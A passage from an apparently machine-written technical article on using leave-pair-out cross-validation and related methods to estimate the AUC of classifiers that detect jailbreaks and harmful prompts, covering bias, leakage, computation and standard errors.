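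How far the estimate falls below the true value depends mainly on the number of attacks. Withholding one of 480 benign prompts removes 0.2% of that class and hardly matters. Withholding one of 20 attacks removes 5% of them, while five-fold cross-validation withholds 20%. With three attacks, leave-pair-out withholds a third of them, and in the five-prompt example it withheld half.

The AUC can be calculated exactly in a toy case where a certain phrase appears in 80% of attacks and 20% of benign prompts. The classifier gives prompts with the phrase a higher score if the phrase was more common among its training attacks than among its training benign prompts, and a lower score if it was less common. If the phrase was equally common in both, every prompt gets the same score. With equal numbers of training examples in each class, a classifier that scores prompts with the phrase higher has a true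 AUC of 0.8, one that scores them lower has 0.2, and one that scores all prompts the same has 0.5.

Trained on one attack and one benign prompt, the classifier is right with probability 0.64, backwards with probability 0.04 and undecided otherwise. Its mean AUC is

$$0.64 \times 0.8 + 0.04 \times 0.2 + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.68.$$

Now suppose the developer has two attacks and two benign prompts and runs leave-pair-out. Working through every possible sample shows that the estimate is 1 with probability 0.4112, 0.5 with probability 0.4864 and 0.25 with probability 0.1024. The mean of these is also 0.68, as the proof requires, although no sample ever gives 0.68. The classifier trained on all four prompts has a mean AUC of 0.738, so leave-pair-out is 0.058 too low on average. The gap closes quickly as the data grow:

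| Examples in each class | Mean leave-pair-out estimate | Mean AUC when trained on all examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.738 |
| 3 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| 4 | 0.765 | 0.780 |

With 20 examples in each class, the gap would be far too small to notice, but this classifier only has to learn which way one feature points. A probe with thousands of weights has much more to learn from each attack, so its gap at 20 attacks is probably larger. No general formula gives the size of that gap.

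The developer can get a rough idea of how the AUC changes with training set size by comparing leave-pair-out with Yousef's scheme using five folds per class. By the same proof, the expectation of Yousef's scheme is $\theta(16, 384)$, compared with $\theta(19, 479)$ for leave-pair-out. If the leave-pair-out estimate is 0.02 higher, the three extra attacks and 95 extra benign prompts seem to have raised the AUC by 0.02, and one more attack would probably add less than 0.01. The difference is noisy too, so the developer can use it as a warning of a steep learning curve but not to correct the estimate.

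### The average model and the model in hand

Even without this gap, $\theta$ is a mean over all the training sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer has drawn only one. Airola distinguishes the conditional performance of a classifier, given its actual training set, from the unconditional performance of the learning algorithm over all training sets. A developer would want the unconditional AUC when choosing between a probe and a fine-tuned classifier for future use, and the conditional AUC when about to deploy a particular probe.

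An estimator has the same bias for the conditional AUC as for the unconditional AUC, because the unconditional AUC is the average of the conditional AUC. Proving that leave-pair-out is nearly unbiased therefore doesn't show which of the two it tracks. In the toy case, the estimate can be far from the conditional AUC. With two examples per class, the estimate is 0.5 in almost half of all samples, yet in 84% of those the classifier trained on all four prompts has the direction right and an AUC of 0.8. In the rare samples where the phrase appears in both benign prompts and neither attack, the estimate is 1 but the classifier's true AUC is 0.2.

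Airola and colleagues proposed leave-pair-out specifically for the conditional AUC, and in their simulations its deviations from that target varied as little as those of the best alternatives. Yousef argues that cross-validation in practice estimates the mean. The two positions are easier to compare with the error written out. Let $S$ be the AUC of the model in hand, $\bar S$ its mean over training sets and $\hat S$ the estimate. Then

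$$E(\hat S - S)^2 = E(\hat S - \bar S)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(S) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(S, \hat S).$$

The estimate is closer to the trained model's AUC than to the mean AUC only if twice the covariance between the estimate and the model's AUC exceeds $\mathrm{Var}(S)$. This requires the estimate to tend to be higher when the model is better.

Yousef measured this on artificial data with two normally distributed classes in five dimensions. He drew 1,000 training sets, compared the resampling estimate from each with the AUC of the classifier trained on that set, measured on a large test set, and repeated this for training sets of different sizes. The correlation between the estimated and actual AUC averaged only 0.29. Two classifiers of nearly equal quality often had estimates on opposite sides of the mean.

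However, the actual AUCs also varied much less than the estimates, with a standard deviation about 0.41 times as large. If the estimate is unbiased, these two averages imply that its typical error is about 3.5% smaller for the AUC of the model in hand than for the mean AUC. So in Yousef's data, cross-validation estimates the conditional and unconditional AUC about equally well, as he also writes, because the noise in the estimate is larger than the difference between them.

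A developer can treat a leave-pair-out AUC of 0.9 as an acceptable guess for the deployed probe, but mostly because it estimates the AUC of probes trained in this way on samples of this size. If the 20 attacks happen to be unrepresentative and produce an unusually poor probe, the estimate may give little sign of it.

### What the guarantee assumes

The result depends on four assumptions. The first three make each held-out pair representative of the inputs the classifier will receive, and the last is about whether the AUC is worth estimating.

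1. **Future prompts come from the same distributions as the data.** The "random attack" in the proof is a random draw from whatever process produced the 20 attacks. The mix of classes may change, because the proof treats the numbers of attacks and benign prompts as fixed and the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. The attacks themselves may not change, so the guarantee lapses if attackers respond to the classifier with prompts of a new kind.

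2. **The examples within each class are independent, and the two classes are independent of each other.** The developer's attacks violate this, since they come in five families of four. Whichever attack the developer holds out, three close relatives stay in the training set.

3. **The developer repeats the whole training procedure without the held-out pair.** This includes every step that uses the data, such as scaling the features, choosing the layer of the language model and setting the penalty. If the developer chose the layer by looking at all 500 prompts, the held-out pair has already influenced the classifier and the first step of the proof fails.

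4. **The AUC is the quantity the developer wants.** Pahikkala and colleagues give the example of a fixed score with the same mean in both classes but different variances. If both follow a normal distribution, the AUC is 0.5. Yet if the attacks have the larger variance, a high enough threshold will flag a larger share of attacks than of benign prompts. An unbiased estimate of 0.5 would be correct and would still miss what makes such a classifier useful to someone who can tolerate only a few false alarms.

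## Simulations and clinical data that tested leave-pair-out

The proof shows that leave-pair-out is right on average for a sample one pair smaller. It doesn't show how far a single estimate is from the true AUC, or whether a method that needs less computation would do just as well. Researchers have studied both questions with experiments that all follow the same plan. They train a classifier on a small sample, estimate its AUC from that sample alone, and compare the estimate with the classifier's AUC on a large amount of other data. Over many samples, the average difference gives the bias, and the average absolute difference shows how wrong a single estimate tends to be.

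### The samples and the classifiers

Airola and colleagues compared leave-pair-out with pooled and averaged cross-validation in a large simulation study. The study was feasible only because they had shortcuts for refitting regularized least squares, a form of ridge regression. Airola notes that without these shortcuts, one experiment on sample size would have taken about a billion training runs.

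Smith and colleagues used the patient records described earlier. They had devised leave-pair-out independently and learned later that machine learning researchers already had a name for it. Their 50 Down syndrome data sets and 150 caesarean data sets had about four controls per case and about five cases per predictor. They chose five, half the usual recommendation, to make overfitting a problem. The true AUCs ranged from 0.817 to 0.903 for Down syndrome and from 0.581 to 0.709 for caesareans. They also simulated similar data, with 1,000 data sets per setting, to vary the number of cases and the strength of the signal.

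Montoya Perez and colleagues used the smallest samples. They simulated 30 examples at a time, with 3 to 15 positives, and gave each example 10 or 1,000 features. In some simulations every feature was noise, and in others the two classes differed by one standard deviation on a few features. They tested ridge regression and a vote among the three nearest training examples, running each simulation 10,000 times. They then ran a similar experiment on prostate scans from 20 cancer patients, which contained 85,876 voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan). They drew 617 different samples of 30 voxels, training on each sample and testing on the remaining voxels. The test voxels came from the same 20 patients as the training voxels, so this experiment can't show how well leave-pair-out predicts performance on a new patient.

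Geroldinger and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets in each of 12 scenarios, which combined different sample sizes (50 or 100), shares of positives (25% or 50%) and predictor effects (strong, weak or none). They fitted three kinds of logistic regression with five predictors and measured the true AUC on 100,000 further observations. The signal was weak in every scenario, with an average true AUC of at most 0.684 even when the effects were strong.

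### Leave-pair-out against leave-one-out

Leave-one-out did badly in all of these studies, for the reasons already given. In Geroldinger and colleagues' study, it had the largest bias and root mean squared error of the five methods compared. In the worst scenario, its estimates for ridge regression were 0.274 too low on average. No true AUC averaged more than 0.684, so the average estimate there was at most 0.41, which would suggest a classifier worse than guessing. The bias for the other two kinds of logistic regression was about a quarter as large.

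Leave-pair-out had no detectable bias in either of Smith and colleagues' clinical data sets, whereas leave-one-out estimates were significantly too low in both. They also compared the methods' absolute errors on each data set. The table gives the median of each method's error minus leave-pair-out's, so a positive number means the other method was further from the true value.

| Method | Down syndrome | Caesareans |
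|---|---|---|
| Train on two-thirds, test on one-third | +0.018 | +0.015 |
| Leave-one-out | +0.010 | +0.019 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation, run once | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation, run 20 times | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| Bootstrap | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The differences are statistically significant in the first three rows but not in the last two. These differences are medians, and individual results vary a lot. In at least a quarter of the Down syndrome data sets, splitting the data gave an estimate closer to the true value than leave-pair-out did.

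Montoya Perez and colleagues found that on pure noise, where the true AUC is 0.5, leave-pair-out averaged close to 0.5 for both classifiers, whatever the class mix and the number of features. This follows from the proof, so it mainly confirms that the method works as described. Although leave-pair-out removes a bias, its errors still varied more when only 10% of the examples were positive than when the classes were balanced, and so did those of leave-one-out. With balanced classes, the two methods performed about equally well.

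### When leave-one-out looks harmless

Leave-one-out did as well as leave-pair-out in one setting, ridge regression on noise with many features. Its bias was clear with 10 features but disappeared with 1,000. A probe has thousands of features, so the developer might conclude that leave-one-out is safe and avoid 9,100 training runs.

That would be risky, because the result may depend on how the software treats the constant $b$. Some programs penalize $b$ like the other weights, while others leave it unpenalized, so it can follow the base rate. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. With 30 examples of pure noise (15 in each class, labeled +1 and −1), 1,000 independent standard normal features and a ridge penalty of 1, the held-out scores have a standard deviation of about 0.17.

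If the penalty covers $b$, the model fits the labels with its 1,000 other features and hardly uses the constant. A held-out positive's baseline score is then only about 0.002 lower than a held-out negative's, and the leave-one-out AUC is about 0.50, as in the simulation. If $b$ is not penalized, it follows the average training label, which is 2/29, or 0.069, lower when a positive is held out than when a negative is, and the leave-one-out AUC falls to about 0.39. Logistic regression usually leaves the constant unpenalized, so the leave-one-out AUC of a probe may well be biased however many activations the probe uses.

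### When positives are very few

Leave-pair-out showed the slight downward bias that the theory predicts. In Montoya Perez and colleagues' simulations with real signal, all the cross-validation estimates were somewhat too low. On the prostate scans, the leave-pair-out estimates for ridge regression were close to the true AUC except when the classes were very unequal. According to an earlier version of the study, the bias shrank as the classes became more balanced in simulated data with 10 features.

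The number of positives probably matters more here than their share of the sample. When 10% of 30 examples are positive, there are only three positives, and each round of leave-pair-out trains on two of them. The developer's attacks make up an even smaller share of the data, but each probe still trains on 19 of them.

Smith and colleagues saw the same tendency when they reduced the cases per predictor to five or fewer. Cross-validation, including leave-pair-out, usually underestimated the AUC, though in one simulation it overestimated it. With only three or four attacks, a developer's leave-pair-out estimate is therefore likely to be too low on average, but any single estimate could still be far too high.

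### Repeated k-fold cross-validation

Ordinary k-fold cross-validation comes closest to leave-pair-out when the AUC is calculated in each fold and then averaged, and the whole procedure is repeated with new random folds. One run isn't enough, because the result depends so much on the random folds. When Smith and colleagues reran ten-fold cross-validation 50 times on one Down syndrome data set and one caesarean data set, the single-run estimates had standard deviations of 0.035 and 0.042. When each estimate was an average of 20 runs, the standard deviations fell to 0.008 and 0.009, and the method was as accurate as leave-pair-out on the clinical data. Geroldinger and colleagues, who repeated five-fold cross-validation 40 times, likewise found its results too similar to those of leave-pair-out to recommend one over the other.

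The two methods should agree, because repeated k-fold cross-validation is very similar to leave-pair-out. Suppose the developer uses ten stratified folds, each with two attacks and 48 benign prompts. Every comparison is between two scores from the same probe, trained on 18 attacks and 432 benign prompts. By the proof in the previous section, the estimate has expectation $\theta(18, 432)$, compared with $\theta(19, 479)$ for leave-pair-out. A single run compares only 960 of the 9,600 pairs, but further runs put other pairs in the same fold. After enough runs, nearly every pair has been compared several times, each time with a different probe.

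Repeating ten-fold cross-validation 20 times takes 200 training runs, while leave-pair-out takes 9,600. This is a strong reason to prefer repeated cross-validation for a classifier that is slow to train, such as a fine-tuned language model. But leave-pair-out always gives the same answer on the same data because it doesn't divide the data randomly. Even with 20 repetitions of cross-validation, the Down syndrome estimates ranged from 0.869 to 0.901 depending on the random folds, so a developer could rerun the evaluation and report the most flattering result.

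According to Airola, standard averaging becomes as reliable as leave-pair-out once there are several hundred examples. That probably doesn't hold for the developer's 500 prompts. Each of the ten folds would contain only two attacks, and the result of a single run would still depend heavily on which benign prompts each attack was compared with.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap sometimes performed better than leave-pair-out. In the version Smith and colleagues used, the analyst draws 200 new data sets from the original, with replacement, and trains a model on each. A model's AUC is usually higher on its own resample than on the original data. The average gap estimates the optimism, and the analyst subtracts it from the final model's AUC on its own training data.

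In Smith and colleagues' simulations, the bootstrap generally had a lower mean squared error than cross-validation when there were two cases per predictor, or when there were five and the true AUC was below 0.7. In these conditions, the bootstrap overestimated the AUC by more than cross-validation underestimated it, but its estimates varied less. With at least ten cases per predictor or a true AUC of at least 0.9, the methods performed about equally well.

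Geroldinger and colleagues also found that bootstraps had the lowest errors in all but two of their scenarios. One of these bootstraps, the .632+, combines the AUC on the training data with the AUC on examples left out of each resample. Part of its advantage comes from a rule that keeps its estimates from falling below 0.5, unless the AUC on the training data is below 0.5. If the true AUC is 0.5 or slightly higher, such a rule is bound to reduce the average error. Geroldinger and colleagues point out that other methods can use the same rule by reporting every estimate below 0.5 as 0.5. This lowered the other methods' errors too, but it discards information.

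A more serious problem for a probe is that the ordinary bootstrap can overestimate AUC. Montoya Perez and colleagues tried it on samples of 30 with no signal, and its estimates were too high in every experiment and barely varied between samples. They warn that this can happen with any model flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly, including a linear model with more features than examples.

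An extreme case shows the size of the error. Suppose the 500 prompts have random labels and the probe memorizes its training set, scoring every attack it has trained on above all new prompts and every benign prompt it has trained on below them. It ranks new prompts at random. Its AUC on its own resample is 1. A resample of 500 draws misses both members of a given pair with a probability of about 0.135, so the probe has seen at least one member of 86.5% of the original pairs and ranks all of those correctly. It ranks half of the rest correctly by chance, which makes its AUC on the original data 0.93. The estimated optimism is therefore only 0.07, and the "corrected" AUC is 0.93, whereas leave-pair-out would average 0.5.

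Strong regularization would make the error smaller, and the .632+ bootstrap guards against the error by weighting the left-out examples more heavily as overfitting gets worse. But a developer who doesn't yet know whether the probe works should not use a method that can give 0.93 whether it works or not. The bootstrap's lower squared errors in the medical studies came from models with only a few predictors.

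### From patients to prompts

None of these experiments involved text, and apparently no one has published a test of leave-pair-out on harmful-content classifiers. The nearest evidence from text comes from Forman and Scholz, who found pooling misleading on a text task but did not run leave-pair-out. Applying the medical results to harmful-content classifiers is therefore an inference, and the two settings differ in several ways.

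One difference is the strength of the signal. Fomin's jailbreak probe reached an AUC above 0.9 even on unfamiliar data sets, while most of the models in the medical studies were much weaker. The choice of method should therefore matter less, since Smith and colleagues found that leave-pair-out, repeated cross-validation and the bootstrap gave similar results at AUCs of 0.9 or more. However, their simulations used very few predictors, and a new kind of misuse may be much harder to detect than familiar jailbreaks.

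The features also differ. Montoya Perez and colleagues drew theirs independently of one another, whereas a probe's features are activations that a language model learned to produce from a vast amount of other text. Many of them are correlated, and some may already encode something close to harmfulness. A probe might then need only a few attacks to find the right direction, and leaving one out would make it little worse. If the activations encode that direction only weakly, each attack could matter a great deal. The proof of near-unbiasedness covers both cases, but the spread of the estimates could differ greatly between them.

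The developer's 4% base rate is also below the 10% minimum that Montoya Perez and colleagues used, and the other samples described here were at least 18% positive. This is probably the least worrying difference, because the developer has more attacks than many of the simulated samples had positives, and the additional benign prompts give each attack more comparisons.

Smith and colleagues raise a further doubt about models that also select their variables. Any two leave-pair-out training sets are almost identical, so they tend to lead to the same selection. The same doubt applies when a developer lets the data decide which layer of the language model to probe. Repeating the choice in every round keeps the estimate nearly unbiased, but all 9,600 probes may share the same lucky or unlucky layer, and averaging over them would not cancel the resulting error.

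A researcher with a large collection of labelled attacks, such as that of Alfano and colleagues, could settle much of this by copying Smith and colleagues' design. The researcher would divide the collection into many sets of 20 attacks and 480 benign prompts, train a probe on each set, and compare its leave-pair-out AUC estimate with its AUC on the rest of the collection.

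## Computing the estimate and keeping the held-out pair out of training

According to Airola, the main shortcoming of leave-pair-out is the amount of computation it requires. The developer needs 9,600 training runs, compared with 500 for leave-one-out, and every run must repeat each step that learns from the data. Several methods reduce the computation, but careless shortcuts let information about the held-out pair into training.

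### What 9,600 runs cost

Running leave-pair-out cross-validation on a probe takes little compute. The language model's activations for one prompt don't depend on the other prompts, so the developer can compute them once and reuse them in every run. If fitting a probe takes a tenth of a second, all 9,600 runs take 16 minutes. Fine-tuning a language model takes far longer. At ten minutes per run, 9,600 runs would take 67 days on one machine. Using more machines would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total machine time.

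The developer can speed up each run by starting from the weights of the probe trained on all 500 prompts. This is safe for logistic regression with the usual penalty if each fit runs until it converges, because there is only one best set of weights and the fit reaches it from any starting point. Fine-tuning usually stops before converging, so the final weights would still depend on the held-out pair.

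Another option is to run only a random sample of the pairs. If the AUC is about 0.9, using 500 random pairs instead of all 9,600 adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.013, and using 2,000 adds about 0.007. Giving each attack the same number of benign partners, which is 25 each for 500 pairs, reduces the error a little.

### An exact shortcut for ridge regression

If the probe is a ridge regression on labels of +1 for attacks and −1 for benign prompts, the developer can get all 9,600 results from a single fit. Suppose the developer replaced the labels of a held-out pair with the scores that a probe trained without the pair would give those two prompts. Training on all 500 prompts would then produce that same probe, because the two extra examples would add no error. Ridge scores are a linear function of the labels, so this condition gives two equations for the two unknown scores.

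Let $K$ be the 500 × 500 matrix of inner products between the prompts' activation vectors, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty and $y$ the vector of labels. Compute $G = (K + \lambda I)^{-1}$ and $\alpha = Gy$ once. For the attack in row $i$ and the benign prompt in row $j$, the difference between their held-out scores is

$$2 - \frac{(G_{jj}+G_{ij})\,\alpha_i - (G_{ii}+G_{ij})\,\alpha_j}{G_{ii}G_{jj}-G_{ij}^2}.$$

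The pair is ranked correctly if this difference is positive. In a small check of the formula, the attacks have values 3 and 1 on a single feature and the benign prompts have values 0 and 2, with $\lambda = 1$ and no constant. Training without the attack at 3 and the benign prompt at 2 gives a weight of 0.5, so the two score 1.5 and 1. The formula gives the same difference of 0.5 without retraining.

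Inverting a 500 × 500 matrix takes a fraction of a second, and each pair then needs only a few multiplications. *RLScore* (Pahikkala and Airola, 2016) describes a free Python library that includes the shortcut. In the paper's benchmarks, it gave the same results as ordinary retraining and could handle data sets orders of magnitude larger. *Learning to rank*, a tutorial for the library, warns that leave-pair-out can become impractical even with the shortcuts, and uses k-fold cross-validation instead.

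The result applies to ridge regression, but a logistic regression trained on the same prompts may rank them differently. A developer who relies on the shortcut should therefore deploy the ridge probe.

### A ranking from a tournament

Montoya Perez and colleagues treat the comparisons as a round-robin tournament to get the single ranking that a ROC curve requires. The developer holds out each possible pair of prompts in turn, including pairs of two attacks or two benign prompts, and the prompt with the higher classifier score wins. A prompt's tournament score is its number of wins, with a tie counting as half. The developer then sorts the prompts by tournament score and draws the ROC curve from that ranking.

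The tournament uses all 124,750 pairs of the 500 prompts, 13 times as many as plain leave-pair-out. It also needs at least three attacks, so that one remains for training when two are held out.

The results can contradict one another, because each comparison uses a different probe. Prompt A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. Montoya Perez and colleagues count these circular triads to measure how unstable the classifier is. With $N$ prompts and $S_i$ wins for prompt $i$, the number of circular triads is

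$$c = \frac{N(N-1)(2N-1)}{12} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i^2.$$

If three prompts have 2, 1 and 0 wins, then $c = 2.5 - 2.5 = 0$. If each has one win, $c = 2.5 - 1.5 = 1$. The coefficient of consistency is $1 - c/c_{\max}$, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest possible number of circular triads, which is $(N^3-N)/24$ for odd $N$ and $(N^3-4N)/24$ for even $N$. The coefficient is 1 when the results form a perfect order and 0 when they are as circular as possible.

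In Montoya Perez and colleagues' simulations, the coefficient was at least 0.96 for ridge regression, and the tournament's AUC was close to that of plain leave-pair-out. The coefficient was somewhat lower for the nearest-neighbour classifier, whose tournament AUC was slightly too low. For comparison, a classifier that scores 30 examples at random in every round has an expected coefficient of 0.1. Montoya Perez and colleagues recommend calculating both AUCs and checking that they agree before using the curve.

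That check is especially important for the developer because 88% of possible triads among the 500 prompts contain only benign prompts, so the coefficient could be close to 1 even if the comparisons that involve attacks were erratic.

A later version uses the quicksort algorithm to avoid most of the comparisons. It picks a prompt at random as the pivot and holds it out together with each of the other prompts in turn. This divides the others into those that score above the pivot and those that score below it, and the algorithm sorts each group the same way. On average, 500 prompts need about 4,800 training runs, half as many as plain leave-pair-out. Its developers found it as accurate as the full tournament. If there are circular triads, though, the order depends on which pivots the algorithm picks. Quicksort has no advantage for ridge regression, where the full tournament takes little compute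 with the shortcut.

### Holding out one attack at a time

All these methods treat benign prompts as though they were scarce, but the developer can easily collect another 10,000 and keep them out of training altogether. This allows a much cheaper design:

1. Hold out one attack and train on the other 19 and the original 480 benign prompts.
2. Use the resulting probe to score the held-out attack and all 10,000 prompts in the pool.
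3. Record the share of the pool that the attack beats, counting ties as half.
4. Repeat this for each attack and average the 20 shares.

With $m$ attacks $a_1, \dots, a_m$, a pool $c_1, \dots, c_N$, and $f_{-i}$ for the probe trained without attack $a_i$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{mN}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{N} H\big(f_{-i}(a_i) - f_{-i}(c_k)\big).$$

The proof for leave-pair-out applies here almost unchanged. Neither the held-out attack nor the benign pool was used to train the probe, so the expected value of each comparison is that probe's true AUC. The expected value of the estimate is therefore $\theta(19, 480)$, the mean AUC of probes trained on 19 attacks and 480 benign prompts, and the estimate doesn't pool scores from different probes. Airola's general formula for averaged cross-validation covers this design because it allows the same benign prompts to appear in every held-out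 set.

The design also provides a ROC curve. If 3% of the pool scores above an attack, the probe can catch that attack only at a false positive rate (FPR) of about 3% or more. The estimated true positive rate (TPR) at a given FPR is the share of attacks that the probe could catch at that FPR. For example, if 14 of the 20 attacks each have at most 1% of the pool scoring above them, the estimated TPR at an FPR of 1% is 70%. The area under this curve equals the AUC estimate, apart from small differences due to ties. The curve doesn't provide a threshold for the deployed probe, because each of the 20 probes has its own scale.

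The pool must come from the same source as the benign prompts the classifier will see, and it shouldn't contain copies of the training prompts. A large pool removes most of the noise from the choice of benign prompts, but the estimate still uses only 20 attacks.

If there are no extra benign prompts, the developer can divide the 480 into five parts and hold out one attack and one part in each run. This is a version of Yousef's scheme with 20 folds of attacks and five of benign prompts. It takes 100 runs, compares all 9,600 pairs and has expectation $\theta(19, 384)$.

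| Method | Training runs | Time at 0.1 seconds per run | Time at 10 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack against a separate pool | 20 | 2 seconds | 3.3 hours |
| One attack and a fifth of the benign prompts | 100 | 10 seconds | 17 hours |
| Leave-one-out | 500 | 50 seconds | 3.5 days |
| Quicksort leave-pair-out | about 4,800 | 8 minutes | 33 days |
| Leave-pair-out | 9,600 | 16 minutes | 67 days |
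| Tournament leave-pair-out | 124,750 | 3.5 hours | 2.4 years |

A separate pool makes it practical to train a fine-tuned classifier on all but one of the attacks in every run. For a probe, the time saved is more useful for repeating the choices made before the final fit.

### What each run must repeat

Scaling is the simplest of the steps that each run must repeat without the held-out pair. Wang (2026), in *An Exploratory Pilot Analysis of Paired PD-L1 and Siglec-15 SPR Sensorgrams*, examined whether sensor readings of two immune-related proteins could separate 10 cancer patients from 10 healthy people. Wang held out all of a person's measurements together and, for each held-out pair, recalculated the means and standard deviations used for scaling from the remaining data. All seven leave-pair-out AUCs equalled those from scaling on the full data. Including the held-out pair in the scaling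 would therefore have been harmless in this study, but excluding it takes almost no extra computation.

Features built from other examples can cause more trouble. Airola describes an experiment that ranked candidate grammatical analyses of sentences, using features based on each candidate's similarity to a set of reference examples. Some references belonged to the held-out fold, and leaving them in the calculation made the estimated error almost four times that of the correct method when regularization was weak. The gap disappeared with strong regularization. A leak can therefore also make a model look worse than it is. A developer who uses each prompt's similarity to the 20 known attacks as a feature must likewise drop the held-out attack from the list.

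Choosing among many versions of the classifier usually makes the estimate too high. Suppose a developer with 20 attacks and 480 benign prompts runs leave-pair-out on probes from 30 layers of the language model and reports the best AUC. If no layer contains any signal, each estimate will average 0.5, with a standard deviation of at least roughly 0.066, the value for a fixed score. The best of 30 independent estimates would then average about 0.63. Estimates from neighbouring layers are correlated, which reduces the error but does not remove it.

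With enough data, this effect is negligible. RLScore's *LeavePairOutRLS* chooses the penalty strength by comparing leave-pair-out AUCs. In the example from *Learning to rank*, the best of 20 settings scored 0.8578 in leave-pair-out cross-validation and 0.8571 on test data. With only 20 attacks, the developer can still choose a layer or penalty this way, but should not report the highest leave-pair-out AUC as the estimate of performance.

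Nested cross-validation keeps the choice of layer from inflating the estimate by repeating that choice in every run. After holding out a pair, the developer runs a second cross-validation on the remaining 498 prompts, chooses the best layer, trains a probe on that layer and only then scores the pair. The chosen layer may differ between runs, which is acceptable because the estimate applies to the whole procedure of choosing a layer and training a probe.

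Nesting one leave-pair-out inside another for 30 layers would take 2.6 billion fits, or more than eight years at a tenth of a second each. Using separate benign pools requires far fewer. For each held-out attack, the developer holds out each of the other 19 in turn, compares it with one benign pool, and picks the layer with the highest average. The developer then trains a probe on that layer with all 19 attacks and uses it to rank the first held-out attack against a second pool. A probe trained without attacks 3 and 7 can be used to choose the layer for either of them, so each layer needs only 190 fits, one for each pair of attacks. The 5,700 fits for 30 layers and the 20 final ones take less than ten minutes in total.

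### Variants generated from the attacks

Synthetic training data can leak information about the held-out attack, and this is easy to miss. In Peng and colleagues' work, a language model summarized the strategy of a known jailbreak and then wrote a new attack in the same style with a different harmful request. When trained on one real example of each strategy, the fine-tuned classifier let through about 12% of test attacks. Adding the variants from 1,000 generation attempts per strategy reduced this to 1.3%. Training on variants also roughly halved the attack success rate against a logistic regression on prompt embeddings, which is similar to the developer's probe.

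If the developer generates 50 variants of each of the 20 attacks and then runs leave-pair-out, holding out only the original attack leaves its 50 variants in the training set. The probe has then already learned the style of the attack it is about to score. Peng and colleagues avoided a related problem by using different harmful requests for the training and test attacks. But their test was supposed to include known strategies, whereas the developer wants to know how well the probe detects an attack it has not seen.

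The solution is to record which attack each variant came from and remove those variants whenever that attack is held out, which avoids generating the variants again. But if the language model saw five of the 20 attacks, chosen at random, each time it wrote a variant, each attack will have influenced about a quarter of the variants. Removing that many would make the training set unrepresentative, so it is better to generate a new set without the held-out attack. Variants should also never serve as test attacks, because a thousand variants of 20 attacks still contain information about only 20 attacks.

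The same rule applies to harmless lookalikes, which developers sometimes write to reduce false alarms. A harmless version of the held-out attack left in the training set with a benign label can make the estimate too low. The rule also applies to stored examples. One of Peng and colleagues' defences gives a language model the five known attacks or variants most similar to the prompt it is classifying. Unless the developer removes the held-out attack from that store, those five will include the prompt itself, listed as a known attack.

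Some synthetic data isn't derived from the attacks, such as the examples that Sharma and colleagues generated from a list of rules. Such data can stay in every training set if nobody consulted the 20 attacks when writing the rules.

Parker and colleagues' label-shuffling test can reveal many of these leaks. The developer must shuffle the labels and then run the entire pipeline, including choosing the layer and generating variants of the prompts now labelled as attacks. If the pipeline chooses the layer outside the cross-validation or leaves variants of the held-out attack in training, the average AUC will probably be above 0.5.

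### Choices that no rerun can undo

This test works only for steps that a program can repeat. Often a person has read all 20 attacks, noticed that many involve role-play, and added a feature or rewritten a judge's instructions to catch it. Leave-pair-out can't show what that person would have done after reading only 19.

Wang's study has this problem because earlier exploration of the same patients helped define the features and suggested the weights for one of its scores. That score gives 85% of the weight to how much of the sensor's response remained after the injection and 15% to the shape of the early response. Wang states that leave-pair-out cannot remove the effect of this earlier selection and describes the result as an assessment of a fixed procedure, not independent validation. Wang adds that any new search for weights would need an inner training loop. Even with weights chosen on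 the same patients, the combined score had an AUC of 0.619 on the 13 patients with complete data, the same as the score without the shape measurement.

The language model can be another source of leakage. If the 20 attacks were public before its training ended, the model may have learned to recognize them, and its activations may separate them more clearly than they would separate new attacks. Refitting the probe doesn't remove this leakage because it doesn't change the activations.

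A developer can limit the problem by writing down the candidate layers, penalties and prompts before looking at the attacks, and letting a program choose among them inside each run. If someone has already made choices by hand, only attacks that played no part in those choices can give an unbiased estimate. Attacks collected after the developer has fixed the design will work, even if there are only a few.

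## How uncertain the estimate is with few attacks

A leave-pair-out estimate can be far from the true AUC even if it is nearly unbiased and the pipeline has no leaks. The errors average out only over many samples of attacks, and the developer has one sample. With 20 attacks, the variance, which measures how much estimates differ from sample to sample, is large. If the true AUC is 0.90, the developer could easily get 0.85 or 0.95.

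### Why 9,600 pairs are not 9,600 observations

The 9,600 comparisons are far from independent. Each attack takes part in 480 of them, and if an attack looks like an ordinary prompt, many of its comparisons will come out wrong together. The standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples) is therefore larger than it would be with independent comparisons. If they were independent and each came out right with probability 0.9, it would be $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/9600}$, or 0.003.

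It is more accurate to treat each attack as one result, the share of benign prompts that it outscores. The AUC estimate is the average of these 20 shares. If the shares have a standard deviation of 0.21, which is typical for an AUC of 0.90, the standard error is about $0.21/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.046. That is 15 times what it would be if the comparisons were independent, so the 9,600 pairs are about as informative as 42 independent ones. Adding benign prompts would make each share more precise, but the estimate would still be an average of only 20 shares.

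### The Hanley-McNeil formula

Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 that gives the standard error from the AUC and the two sample sizes. With $m$ attacks, $n$ benign examples and a true AUC of $A$,

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random attacks both outscore the same random benign example, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random attack outscores two random benign examples. If comparisons that share an example were independent, both probabilities would equal $A^2$, so $Q_1 - A^2$ and $Q_2 - A^2$ measure how strongly such comparisons tend to agree. Hanley and McNeil approximate $Q_1$ as $A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2$ as $2A^2/(1+A)$, which are exact if the scores follow exponential distributions.

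For $A = 0.9$, $Q_1 - A^2$ is 0.00818 and $Q_2 - A^2$ is 0.04263. With 20 attacks and 480 benign prompts, the three terms of the numerator are 0.09, 0.16 and 20.42. Their sum divided by 9,600 is 0.00215, and the square root is 0.046. Nearly all of it comes from the third term, in which $n$ almost cancels, leaving $0.04263/m$. This is why the number of attacks matters so much more than the number of benign prompts:

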